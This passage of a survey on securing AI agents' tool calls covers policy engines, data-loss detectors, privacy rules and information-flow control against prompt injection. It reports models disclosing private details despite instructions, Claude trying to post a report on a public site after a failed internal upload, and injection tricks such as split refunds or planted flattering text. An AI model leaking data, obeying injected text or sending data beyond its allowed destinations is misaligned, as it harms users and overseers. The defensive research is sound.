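Google Cloud's gateway sends proposed calls to a policy engine, where a language model applies the administrator's English rules directly, without translating them into code. One of Google's example rules is "Disallow automated processing of refund requests, for amounts in excess of $75." Under this rule, the engine should reject a call that refunds $89.

A rule can apply to all of an agent's tools or to one. Google advises naming the argument in the rule, as in "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less" for a tool with an argument called `amount`, which makes the English version look much like the Cedar one.

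Google presents the approach as suited to rules that are "too complex to hard-code", such as requiring an invoice to be approved before an agent submits it. The model may understand such a rule, but the engine can't check the approval if it is recorded only in an accounting database and never appears in the conversation. The engine could add up the refunds in one conversation, but the inputs Google lists don't include a total from other conversations. Google recommends keeping ordinary access controls and rate limits alongside the engine.

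| | Rules as code | English rules judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The author has to resolve it when writing the rule | The model resolves it at each call |
| Repeatability | The same inputs give the same verdict | The verdict can vary between runs and between models |
| Cost of a check | Microseconds to milliseconds | The tokens and delay of a model call |
| Who can write the rule | A developer, or a model whose draft somebody reviews | Anyone who can state the rule clearly |

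If a customer returns a $40 item from an $89 order, the Cedar rule allows the refund because it tests the refund's size. Google's sentence about "amounts in excess of $75" most naturally refers to the refund too, but a model could mistakenly apply it to the order. If the agent instead refunds $45 and then $44 on the same order, the Cedar rule allows both payments. A model that reads the conversation may recognise them as one $89 refund, even though no policy author anticipated the trick.

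Repeatability matters when a company has to explain a decision or test a change. Claude Code's checker did not always repeat its verdicts in the November study, and a policy engine that depends on a model can vary in the same way. *FAVA* (2026) argues that instructions in natural language are "fundamentally too ambiguous for rigorous enforcement". This overstates the problem for a plain dollar limit, but using a model to check one adds cost and a chance of error without making the rule any clearer. Google Cloud's documentation gives no error rates for its engine.

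Shivakumar and colleagues estimate that a typical model call takes 1 to 10 seconds, while their rules take microseconds. Rules written in English are attractive mainly because a compliance officer can write or change one without waiting for a developer. Also, a rule such as "do not send marketing offers to a customer who has just reported a death in the family" has no obvious field for code to test.

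Some systems combine checks in code with a model's judgment. *Sapien* uses code to enforce the order of calls and the values in them, and lets the policy author assign individual conditions to a model. *PolicyGuide* (2026) has a model judge an agent's progress through a fixed graph of the steps in a procedure. The user's messages are enough to establish choices and consent, but a tool result must confirm any fact about eligibility, which would prevent a customer from qualifying for a refund merely by claiming to be eligible.

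### From a policy document to code

Most organisations already have their rules in manuals, and several projects use models to turn such text into a form that software can check. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and evaluates an agent's sequence of actions against them. According to *AgentGuardian* (2026), ShieldAgent does this with probabilistic rule circuits, which combine the rules to estimate how likely the actions are to comply. GuardAgent uses a model to turn a request for protection into code that checks another agent's actions. Wang and colleagues object that developers have to set GuardAgent up by hand for each agent. In FAVA, a model translates the task into a structured list of permissions, and a solver uses that list to decide whether to authorise an action.

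When code or a solver checks actions against a rule, a mistake in translating the policy into that rule produces the wrong result every time the rule applies. Wang and colleagues measured such mistakes by having OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. For a coding agent and a robotic arm, they gave the model a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the robotic arm, the abstract reports that 95.6% of the actions the rules stopped were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71.0% of the dangerous actions. Elsewhere the paper describes 95.6% as the share of dangerous cases caught, so the robot results need some caution.

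The mistakes themselves are more informative:

- Some rules were too narrow. A rule to protect critical configuration files covered only the files and folders named in the examples.
- Others were too broad. The model turned a vague instruction about the dangers of pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant.
- A rule for a self-driving car in fog or rain applied the speed limit of 30 km/h only in the fast lane.
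- One rule against heating unsuitable objects failed to recognise that a kettle full of wine was unsafe to put on a stove.

Wang and colleagues recommend writing the original requirements more precisely. An insurer's manual shows why that can be difficult. "A supervisor must sign off every refusal" sounds precise, but the arguments of `send_email` do not show whether an email is a refusal. A rule that searches for the word "refused" would miss a letter that says "turned down". A rule that blocks every email about a claim the database lists as refused and unsigned would catch the letter to Ms Ortega, but it would also block a note asking her for a missing receipt. The manual does not specify which version to use, so whoever translates it into rules has to choose.

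Translating the manual into code in advance lets a supervisor read the finished rule and a developer test it on old cases before any agent depends on it. A solver can help find gaps in the code, but it cannot confirm that the code matches the manual, because the manual is not written in logic.

### Aegis and the Open Agent Passport

Two systems apply written rules as general-purpose firewalls for tool calls. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe one that developers can add to an existing agent with two lines of code. It handles each call in three stages:

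1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text buried up to 32 levels deep. If it has to cut anything off, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as database attacks, hidden shell commands and paths to password files.
3. It tests the call against the organisation's policies, written in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what structured data may contain. A model can draft these from an English description.

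The check allows the action, blocks it, or holds it for a human reviewer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. All six wrongly blocked calls were ordinary database queries containing the word `OR`, which also appears in a common attack. A developer can make an exception for the affected tool.

Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks themselves from documented techniques, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. The test also mainly exercised the 22 patterns, which are the same for every company, so it provides little evidence about how well Aegis would enforce a company's own rule on refunds. Aegis does keep one running count: it tracks each agent's calls and limits them to 100 per minute. At $75 a refund, an agent could pay out $7,500 a minute without exceeding that limit, so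 a limit on calls cannot replace a limit on money.

The Open Agent Passport is a specification for authorising tool calls before they run. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) summarises it as a system that intercepts each call, evaluates it against fixed rules and produces a signed record of the decision. The summary reports that, under restrictive policies, no attack succeeded and the median delay was 53 milliseconds, but it gives no false-block rate.

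He and Yu built a similar gate for agents that manage cloud servers. In a test they designed themselves, its written policies blocked 93% of the unsafe actions. The other 7% complied with the policies, but a second check rejected them because they did not fit the agent's stated reasons or its understanding of the system's state. The two checks together added a median of 12.4 milliseconds.

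## Finding sensitive data in what an action would send

A gate can enforce a rule such as "never email medical records to a customer" only if it can recognise a medical record. Companies use data-loss prevention (DLP) software to search employees' outgoing email and uploads for sensitive material. The same software can serve as a data gate for an agent, where it checks the arguments, messages and files in a proposed tool call before the call runs.

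To catch the other driver's medical report in the email to Ms Ortega, the gate has to open the attachment and extract its text. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) explain in *Agents That Know Too Much* that an agent can also leak data through its database queries, its calls to outside services, its memory and its messages to other agents, so filtering the final answer is no longer enough.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its recall (the share of sensitive items it finds) and its precision (the share of its detections that are sensitive). Low recall lets sensitive data out, and low precision causes false blocks.

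### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a pattern that describes the format of a value. For example, a pattern for US Social Security numbers matches three digits, then two, then four, with hyphens between the groups. It will also match a part number in the same format.

Card numbers are easier to tell apart from other numbers, because the last digit depends on all the others. The Luhn test uses this to reject most strings of digits that only look like a card number:

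1. Starting with the second digit from the right, double every other digit.
2. If the result of a doubling is more than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Take the made-up number 4000 1234 5678 9017:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 4 0 0 0 | 1 2 3 4 | 5 6 7 8 | 9 0 1 7 |
| After steps 1 and 2 | 8 0 0 0 | 2 2 6 4 | 1 6 5 8 | 9 0 2 7 |
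| Sum | 8 | 14 | 20 | 18 |

The total is 60, so the number passes. If the last digit were 8, the total would be 61 and the number would fail. Only one final digit works for any first 15 digits, so a random 16-digit order number has a one in ten chance of passing. The test also can't show whether a bank issued the card.

Patterns work well when text follows the expected format. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap: Robustness Risks in PII Detection Systems*, tested Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal information, on 100 tidy synthetic examples and 560 messy ones with problems such as typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio found every Social Security number in both sets, but its recall on card numbers fell from 90% to 70% because unusual spacing broke the pattern. It also missed email addresses written like "john at gmail dot com".

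Products that look for the same kind of value can differ widely in how much of it they find. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large document collection, Presidio found 97% of the Social Security numbers, Google's DLP service 93%, Amazon's detector 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. The auditors recorded 11 kinds of sensitive information, seven of which none of the four products could detect. The products also could not distinguish a home address from an employer's.

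### Fingerprints of known records

Some sensitive values have no distinctive shape. If the insurer's claim numbers have four digits, a pattern for them would also match any four-digit year and many house numbers. But the insurer has a list of its claims, so a matching detector can hash each claim number on the list, hash the candidates in the outgoing text and look for matches. Requiring a second value from the same record nearby, such as the customer's surname, avoids most false matches.

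To protect a whole document, a detector can fingerprint overlapping runs of words. Let F(D) be the set of fingerprints for every run of five words in a protected document D, and F(T) the same set for the outgoing text T. Then:

Share of D found in T = |F(D) ∩ F(T)| ÷ |F(D)|

A 400-word medical report has 396 runs of five consecutive words. If 300 of them appear in the claim file, the share is 76%, which is enough to block the email. However, changing every fifth word of the report would alter every run and reduce the share to zero.

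Matching rarely raises a false alarm, since a match means that the text contains data the company holds. It misses any record missing from the index. A product may also support matching in some places but not others. According to *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* (Bertram, 2026), exact data match, the version in Microsoft's DLP product Purview, never triggers when someone pastes text into a browser.

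A company can also list sensitive terms by hand. In Microsoft's example, an administrator registers the code name of a confidential merger. If a request to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, contains that name, Purview blocks the request. A request that described the merger without using the code name would presumably pass.

### Names, places and Presidio

Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to label people, places and organisations based on the surrounding words. It handles cases that pattern matching cannot, such as whether "Rose" is a person or a flower.

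Presidio combines this method with patterns. *Hardening x402* (2026), which uses Presidio to filter the data attached to agents' payments, describes an analyser that returns the type, position and confidence score of each detection, and an anonymiser that replaces the detected text with a placeholder. The scores are rules of thumb, not probabilities. A pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0, depending on whether a checksum confirms it, while scores for names come from spaCy, an open-source language library. The operator sets a minimum score, and a higher minimum means fewer false alarms but more misses.

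Presidio's measured performance depends heavily on the text and the scoring. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) used maths lessons, where Presidio mistook ordinary numbers for personal details. *PIIBench* (2026) combined several datasets and counted a detection only if its boundaries and type were exactly right. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scores the most sensitive details separately.

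| Test of Presidio | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zafar and Nowaczyk, tidy text | 76% | 89% |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk, messy text | 74% | 78% |
| *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* | 25% | 75% |
| *PIIBench* | 15% | 13% |
| *REDACT*, most sensitive details | Not given | 7% |

The strict scoring in *PIIBench* matters much less for a gate that blocks the whole message than for redaction, where half an address left in the text may still identify someone. Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers in *PIIBench*, although it has a detector for them. This may be because invented card numbers often fail the Luhn checksum.

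On messy text, Presidio still found 95% of people's names, but its recall for places fell from 73% to 46%. Many of the missed places were invented towns such as "Kellieborough", so it might do better with real ones. Presidio also labelled plain numbers such as 6574 as dates, and only 49% of its date-of-birth detections in the messy text were correct.

Language models do better on details that have no fixed form. In *REDACT*, GPT-4.1 found 74% of the most sensitive details and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. A specialised model isn't necessarily better. OpenAI's privacy-filter model had 62% precision and 63% recall on 100 synthetic examples in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026).

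Zafar and Nowaczyk also tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model that a company can run on its own machines. It found only 54% of the card numbers in messy text, largely because it labelled many of the others as Social Security numbers. That mistake is harmless if the gate blocks both. More seriously, 14 of its 560 replies were in a format the software could not read, so those examples went unchecked.

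Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running several detectors together, so that a value goes undetected only if all of them miss it. They did not test the combination, which would also produce every detector's false alarms. The benefit depends on the detectors missing different values. Presidio and spaCy, for example, had identical recall for people and places because Presidio uses spaCy to find them.

### Passwords and keys

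A leaked password or API key (a string that gives a program access to a service) can do more damage than a leaked name, because whoever obtains it can act with its owner's permissions. General detectors of personal information may not cover such credentials. The test data for *SurrogateShield* (2026), a tool that hides personal details from a model, included 32 API keys, a type of data that Presidio does not cover.

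Credential scanners look for the fixed prefixes that some providers put on their keys, for telltale text such as `api_key=`, or for strings that look random. The last method raises many false alarms in software projects, where random-looking identifiers are common.

Credentials can also appear in the output of commands. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe a case from a review of agent logs. A debugging command listed the programs running on a computer, including the full command that had started an experiment. That command contained an Azure key, written as a fallback in case a setting was empty. Nobody had typed the key into the conversation, but the harness sent it to the model with the rest of the output. A scanner that expects `api_key=` followed by a value could easily miss it.

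### Reworded and encoded data

Matching depends on the text keeping its original form. A paraphrase breaks up the runs of words that a document fingerprint relies on, a translation replaces nearly all of them, and an encoding can hide names and numbers too. This can happen without an attacker, since agents routinely summarise and translate. In *REDACT*, Presidio found only 2% of partly stated details and 7% of disguised ones.

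A language model can often interpret a paraphrase, but it may have no way to detect that the information came from a confidential file. This is the main reason to track where data came from, so that a summary of a medical report still counts as medical data.

### The same data at a different destination

Finding sensitive data is not enough to tell whether an action is wrong, because that also depends on who could read the data. A coding agent may push a company's code to a shared repository many times a day. This is routine if only the team can read the repository, but it leaks the code if the repository is public.

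In August 2026, Anthropic described auto mode rules that distinguish secrets from information that may be confidential and state where the agent may access and share each. Before a push or a pull request, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These rules were among the changes Anthropic made after Apollo Research's attacks, so they may account for part of the improvement Apollo measured. The 5.7% miss rate on synthetic leaks dates from March, before Anthropic announced the rules.

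A simple data gate for code pushes might combine content and destination like this:

| Content of the push | Team's private repository | Public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation already published | Allow | Allow |
| The company's own code | Allow | Block |
| A working password | Block | Block |

The gate blocks the password even in the private repository, because everyone with access to the repository could use it. A visibility check also only confirms who can see the repository at the moment of the push. If someone makes the repository public a month later, all the code in it leaks without another push.

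An agent may change where it sends data partway through a task. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

Purview can apply a destination check to a single request. *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) explains that when a Copilot prompt contains card numbers, an administrator's rule can block just the external web search. Copilot still answers from the company's internal documents. Microsoft also offers a stricter rule that stops Copilot from answering at all.

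Labels such as "public" and "private" are too coarse to determine what can be sent to Ms Ortega. Her address is outside the company, and she should receive the letter but not the other driver's medical report.

### Redacting, replacing, asking and blocking

A data gate that finds something sensitive has five options:

- Allow the action, if the destination may receive the data.
- Redact the data by deleting it or putting a generic label in its place.
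- Replace the data with a stand-in, and keep the original so that software can restore it later.
- Ask a person.
- Block the action.

Redaction works when the recipient doesn't need the data. The insurer could remove the medical report from the claim file and still send Ms Ortega everything she needs. But an email to `[EMAIL]` will not arrive, and a payment needs the real card number. Redaction can also mislead the model. If a command contains the label `API_KEY` in place of the key, the model may conclude that the key is missing. False alarms are also harder to notice with redaction than with blocking. A blocked message produces an error, but a maths exercise with some of its numbers wrongly removed may reach a student who can't tell what is wrong.

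Asking a person makes sense when the decision depends on facts the gate doesn't have. For example, when an employee pastes card numbers into ChatGPT, Purview can block the paste or show a warning that the employee can override.

Replacing sensitive data avoids some of these problems. *SurrogateShield* swaps personal details for stand-ins before a query goes to a model, then restores the originals in the reply. Across 1,124 test queries, none of the personal details listed in the answer key reached the model, and no stand-ins remained in the replies users saw.

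### SlotGuard's placeholders

An agent can send data out without calling any outside tool, because the conversation itself, tool results included, goes to the company that runs the model. SlotGuard keeps private values in that conversation on the user's own computer:

1. Before the harness sends the conversation, SlotGuard searches it for private values with a set of rules. A small local model can suggest further values, which SlotGuard accepts only if they actually occur in the text and have a permitted type.
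2. It replaces the private parts of file paths with typed placeholders. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The model can still tell that this is a PDF in a legal folder.
3. It replaces each password or key with a fake one in the same format, so commands still look valid.
4. It records each value and its stand-in in a local table, and uses the same stand-in throughout the session.
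5. When the model proposes a tool call, SlotGuard checks that any placeholder is in the table, has the right type and stays within the permitted folders. It then restores the real value on the user's computer.

Behind each readable placeholder is an identifier:

u = HMAC(k, type ‖ value)

HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key k, and ‖ means joining the type and the value. Each session has a new key, so the provider can't link two sessions by comparing identifiers.

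Xia and Park tested SlotGuard on 9,229 file paths that contained 20,814 private characters, and none of those characters reached the provider. They also planted 852 credentials in 200 sessions. SlotGuard leaked none, but a simpler method that used category labels leaked 200 (23.5%). All 200 leaked credentials had been split into pieces that a reader could put back together. SlotGuard caught them because it links related fragments across a session.

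The researchers then compared how often four models completed 200 tasks under each method:

| Model | Real values | Generic redaction | Category labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction made nearly every task fail. Category labels helped, but most of the remaining gap in task success closed only when the replacements kept the original's form, such as a path's folders and file extension. The rules took a median of 14 microseconds per turn, while the optional local model took about 0.75 seconds.

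The leakage figures come from tests on synthetic data in which the researchers already knew where every private value was. On a separate set of 30 file names, the rules alone found 40% of the sensitive ones, and adding the local model raised this to 100%. Xia and Park did not test whether an attacker could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text.

SlotGuard protects data from the model's provider, but it restores the real values before a tool runs, so a hijacked agent could still email them to a stranger. A data gate on outgoing actions therefore has to inspect each tool call after SlotGuard restores the values, because before that it would find only placeholders and fake values.

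### Purview's coverage of agents

Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for managing a company's agents. According to Microsoft (2026), organisations registered more than 50 million agents in it between its launch in May 2026 and November. An administrator can add an agent to a Purview DLP policy by name or through a security group, much like an employee. According to Microsoft's documentation, the policy can then block or record exchanges between agents and people in Teams, email, OneDrive and SharePoint.

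Such a policy could check the email to Ms Ortega. Purview's audit log records an agent's tool calls, but Microsoft does not list them among the interactions that an Agent 365 DLP policy can block. The agent receives no notice when Purview blocks something, so Microsoft tells the agent's owner to monitor the effect on later steps.

Purview can also rely on sensitivity labels, such as one that marks a file as confidential. A label can cover material that no pattern would match. But new content from an Agent 365 agent does not inherit the labels of its sources. If the agent summarises a confidential report, the summary has no label, so Purview has to detect the confidential information from its wording.

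Coverage has gaps that administrators may not expect. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* warns that existing policies don't cover new agents until someone adds them. Coverage also varies by type of agent. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists full information protection for agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but only data classification for agents in Security Copilot and in Fabric, Microsoft's data platform.

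Some of Purview's controls check the prompt instead of the action. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced such a check for agents built in Foundry, its development platform. The check can stop a user from giving an agent a card number, but it does not cover the agent's later tool calls, which may contain a card number that the agent found in a file.

Microsoft has announced DLP for local agents, which run on employees' own computers. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, advises companies to decide which data must never leave through a prompt or a tool call. Most of the features Microsoft announced at its November conference will enter public preview in January 2027. At the start of December, Purview still did not scan files that users upload or link to in Copilot prompts. Microsoft is also improving its built-in detectors. This will change what existing policies match, so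 Hoitingh recommends retesting those policies for new false blocks and gaps.

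## Deciding whether data may be used for this purpose and recipient

To write to Ms Ortega, an agent may have to open the whole claim file, because it contains the reason for the refusal. That gives the agent access to the other driver's medical report, but not permission to include any of it in the letter. A data gate therefore needs rules for which values the agent may copy into which argument, for what purpose and for which destination. Most permission systems deal only with access and, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* points out, do not determine these things.

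### Contextual integrity

Much of the research on such rules builds on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. It holds that a disclosure is acceptable if five parameters all fit the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the data subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the sender may pass it on).

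Suppose a customer gives a shop their home address for a delivery, and the shop later wants to use it for marketing.

| Parameter | Delivery | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The customer | The customer |
| Sender | The shop | The shop |
| Recipient | A courier | An advertising firm |
| Information type | Home address | Home address |
| Transmission principle | Only to deliver this order | Only with consent, which the customer has not given |

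The address is equally secret in both columns, but only the first flow is proper. A gate could detect the second by checking the recipient. If the shop hired the same courier to deliver an advertising catalogue, only the transmission principle would differ. The tool call that books the courier could be identical in both cases, so the gate would need information about the purpose from another source.

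In 2006, Barth, Nissenbaum and two colleagues expressed norms from legislation in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "consent must come before disclosure". Thornton and colleagues stress that the norm is an input to this framework, so somebody has to supply it before software can test a data flow against it.

### Written instructions as a boundary

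The simplest way to supply a norm is to include it in the agent's instructions. *The Claws in Plain Sight*, published in August 2026, measured how well this works. Each session gave a model an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to draft a tool call for a product offer. The model could read the four details but was not authorised to pass them on. Most sessions also included text requesting the details, with varying insistence.

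Five models each went through the same 24 sessions, one for each combination of six pressure levels and four versions of the privacy rule, for a total of 120 sessions. A session counted as a disclosure if any of the four details appeared in the arguments of the call.

| Privacy rule in the instructions | All models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
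|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Share as little as possible | 60.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Do not send these four details | 46.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The same, tied to purpose and destination, with priority over other text | 26.7% | 0% | 0% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| All sessions | 50.0% | 62.5% | 45.8% | 75.0% | 45.8% | 20.8% |

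The strongest instructions cut disclosure from 66.7% to 26.7% overall, but the effect varied by model. Both DeepSeek models stopped disclosing anything, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed details as often as it had with no rule. Each model had only six sessions under each rule, so small differences in these percentages mean little.

The models in the first row had no rule to follow, so their disclosures do not count as disobedience. In the 90 sessions that did state a rule, models broke it 40 times (44%). The average disclosure contained 3.25 of the four details in the profile. Claude Haiku 4.5's low total is partly due to formatting, because only 14 of its 24 replies contained arguments that the software could read. It disclosed details in 5 of those 14 (36%).

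An instruction therefore makes disclosure less likely, but an organisation can learn by how much only by testing its own model. A boundary would be stronger because it would hold whichever model the organisation used. The models' replies were also a poor warning of disclosure. The two DeepSeek models disclosed details in 26 sessions, and none of their replies contained the language about prohibitions and exceptions that the researchers searched for.

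The study used a single task, but a broader test had a similar result. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 invented scenarios, such as an email asking a foundation for a grant. A prompt that stressed privacy reduced leaks for all six commercial models. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, which fell from 23.3% to 14.5%. In one case, GPT-5.5 told the foundation how much money the applicant had in the bank. The researchers selected scenarios in which models tend to leak, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

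### A monitor for purpose, destination and field

*The Claws in Plain Sight* proposes moving the decision out of the model. Let d be a piece of data, s its source, p the purpose of the task, r the destination and f the field of the tool call in which the data appears. A violation occurs when:

(d is in the agent's context) and (d appears in f) and not allow(s, d, p, r, f)

The function "allow" comes from a trusted policy. A monitor evaluates it before each call runs:

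1. It looks up the tool in a register, which fixes the tool's destination and the fields it may receive. It rejects unknown tools and fields.
2. It takes the purpose from the active task, so a purpose that the model writes into the call has no effect.
3. It searches every argument for protected values.
4. It checks each value it finds against the purposes, destinations and fields permitted for that value.

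In the courier example, the second step would distinguish the delivery from the catalogue, provided trusted software had started each task with the right purpose.

The monitor also detects values that registered software has derived from protected data. Suppose a program converts an income of $175,000 into the customer tier "premium", and the policy permits this for financing but not for marketing. The monitor would block a marketing call that contained "premium", even if the call did not include the income. It would miss a paraphrase or an unregistered calculation.

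The published results only confirm that the software works as designed. The researchers replayed prepared calls based on 12 of the synthetic sessions. In one test, the monitor blocked all 12 prohibited calls. In another, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three permitted ones. The calls went to a harmless local destination, and the monitor had complete information about every value. Three permitted calls are far too few to estimate a false-block rate, and neither test ran the monitor inside a working agent.

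### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control tracks where data came from instead of what it looks like, so paraphrasing the data doesn't defeat it. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for ordinary programs. Lahjouji and Colaco compare nine kinds of privacy protection for agents and find that only information-flow control covers both leaks assembled from several harmless pieces and inferences built up over a session. They recommend it to developers who can adopt only one advanced protection.

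*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which every piece of data has a label with two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it.

Labels then propagate. If the agent combines x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

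readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Data made by combining two inputs is untrusted if either input is. A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used.

The check takes place when the agent proposes to send something. If R is the set of recipients, the confidentiality rule is:

Allow if R ⊆ readers(data)

A second rule can require that the agent decided on the action in a trusted context, so that an outsider's text could not have prompted it. In the example of the letter to Ms Ortega, the handler's request is labelled as trusted and readable by anyone.

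| Step | Label on the new item | Label on the agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the refusal decision | Handler, supervisor, Ms Ortega; trusted | Handler, supervisor, Ms Ortega; trusted |
| 2. It reads the other driver's medical report | Handler, supervisor, other driver; untrusted | Handler, supervisor; untrusted |
| 3. It writes an email to Ms Ortega | Handler, supervisor; untrusted | Handler, supervisor; untrusted |

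Ms Ortega is not a permitted reader of the email, so the gate blocks it. The gate would also block the email if the agent had summarised the report or translated it into Spanish.

It would also block a proper letter that did not mention the report, because the agent had read the report before writing. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this label creep, where an agent's context collects restrictions as it works until hardly any action passes.

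In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a tool may send data if either rule is satisfied, so an action decided in a trusted context may send data to someone outside the list of readers, on the assumption that the user intended it. This stops an attacker from stealing data but doesn't prevent an honest mistake. If the insurer's own doctor had written the medical report, the whole context would be trusted and the email could go out with the report attached. To prevent that, the insurer would have to enforce the confidentiality rule even when the context is trusted.

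### Three ways to limit label creep

CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS all track labels, but they differ in how they keep restricted data from affecting everything the agent does.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything risky. Data that arrives later can fill in arguments but cannot change the sequence. CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans without seeing untrusted content and a second model with no tools reads it. For the letter, the plan might be to fetch the decision, have the second model draft the text, and send it. The drawback is that the plan cannot depend on what the agent finds. Kolluri and colleagues give this as the main difference between CaMeL and FIDES.

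FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, hides data only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. It stores such data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, and the gate then checks the label on the contents. In the letter example, FIDES would store the medical report in a variable, the context would keep its label from step 1, and the email would pass the gate unless the agent attached the variable.

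If the plan depends on hidden data, FIDES can ask a separate model that has no tools. For example, a user might ask the agent to check some emails for a meeting request and add any it finds to the calendar. The separate model may answer only yes or no. An attacker who controlled that answer could pass on just one bit, which is too little to carry a new instruction, so a policy can safely let the planning model read it. The planning model can also open the variable completely and accept the stricter label.

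RTBAS, from Zhong and colleagues, estimates which parts of the conversation the next action needs. One version uses a language model for this, and another uses a small trained network that examines attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. RTBAS combines the labels of only the selected parts, then deletes everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one before the agent's model writes the call. For the letter, it would ideally select the refusal decision and delete the medical report. If the call still breaks the policy, RTBAS asks the user for approval. A wrong estimate may leave the agent without something it needs or cause an unnecessary approval request, but the agent cannot leak a part that RTBAS has deleted.

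FIDES and RTBAS both have published results on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. Kolluri and colleagues report CaMeL's result only as a combined figure with FIDES. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) judge in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that CaMeL provably keeps outsiders' text from determining the agent's actions and keeps data from flowing where the policy forbids.

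| System | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None that its policies cover, by Qu and colleagues' assessment | Up to 30% fewer completed |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | 0, compared with 152 for an unprotected agent | About 50% completed, compared with 84% unprotected |
| RTBAS with GPT-4o | None that broke its policy | 7.4% to 10% fewer completed without attacks, up to 3% fewer under attack |

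The FIDES percentages are plain averages over the benchmark's four areas of work. Costa and colleagues emphasise instead that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Both comparisons are correct, but a company that currently has no such rules would see the fall from 84% to 50%. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, the advantage over the basic agent grew to 16%.

RTBAS reduced task completion only slightly on average, but in tasks based on the messaging service Slack, completion fell to 33% with one version and 22% with the other. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a website and act on what it finds, which Zhong and colleagues consider unsafe without a person's approval. In the banking tasks, RTBAS also roughly doubled the running time and cost.

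The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it, which no real company could do in advance. In RTBAS's tests, one planted instruction went untracked because it was in text the researchers had labelled as the user's own. The zeros also don't count some kinds of harm. In FIDES, an attacker's email can still make the separate model write a false summary, since this changes neither the agent's actions nor who receives the data. Qu and colleagues say that, under CaMeL, flattering text planted in a research paper could similarly bias an agent's review of it without causing a forbidden call.

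Most of these tests concern attackers, but Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks in which an agent might accidentally disclose private details while shopping, booking flights or handling payments. Asking the user about every call led to needless questions in 30% of the tasks. RTBAS with a language model as judge reduced this to 8%, but in 11% of the tasks it hid data and carried on when it should have asked the user.

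Every label also depends on the tools. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that sends the user a message containing private data, then reads it back with a tool that labels all sent messages as public. The data loses its restriction without leaving the user's account. A dishonest tool is worse, because it can secretly send data anywhere. Qu and colleagues therefore treat tool honesty as a separate requirement, which CaMeL assumes but does not enforce.

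### Fewer approvals

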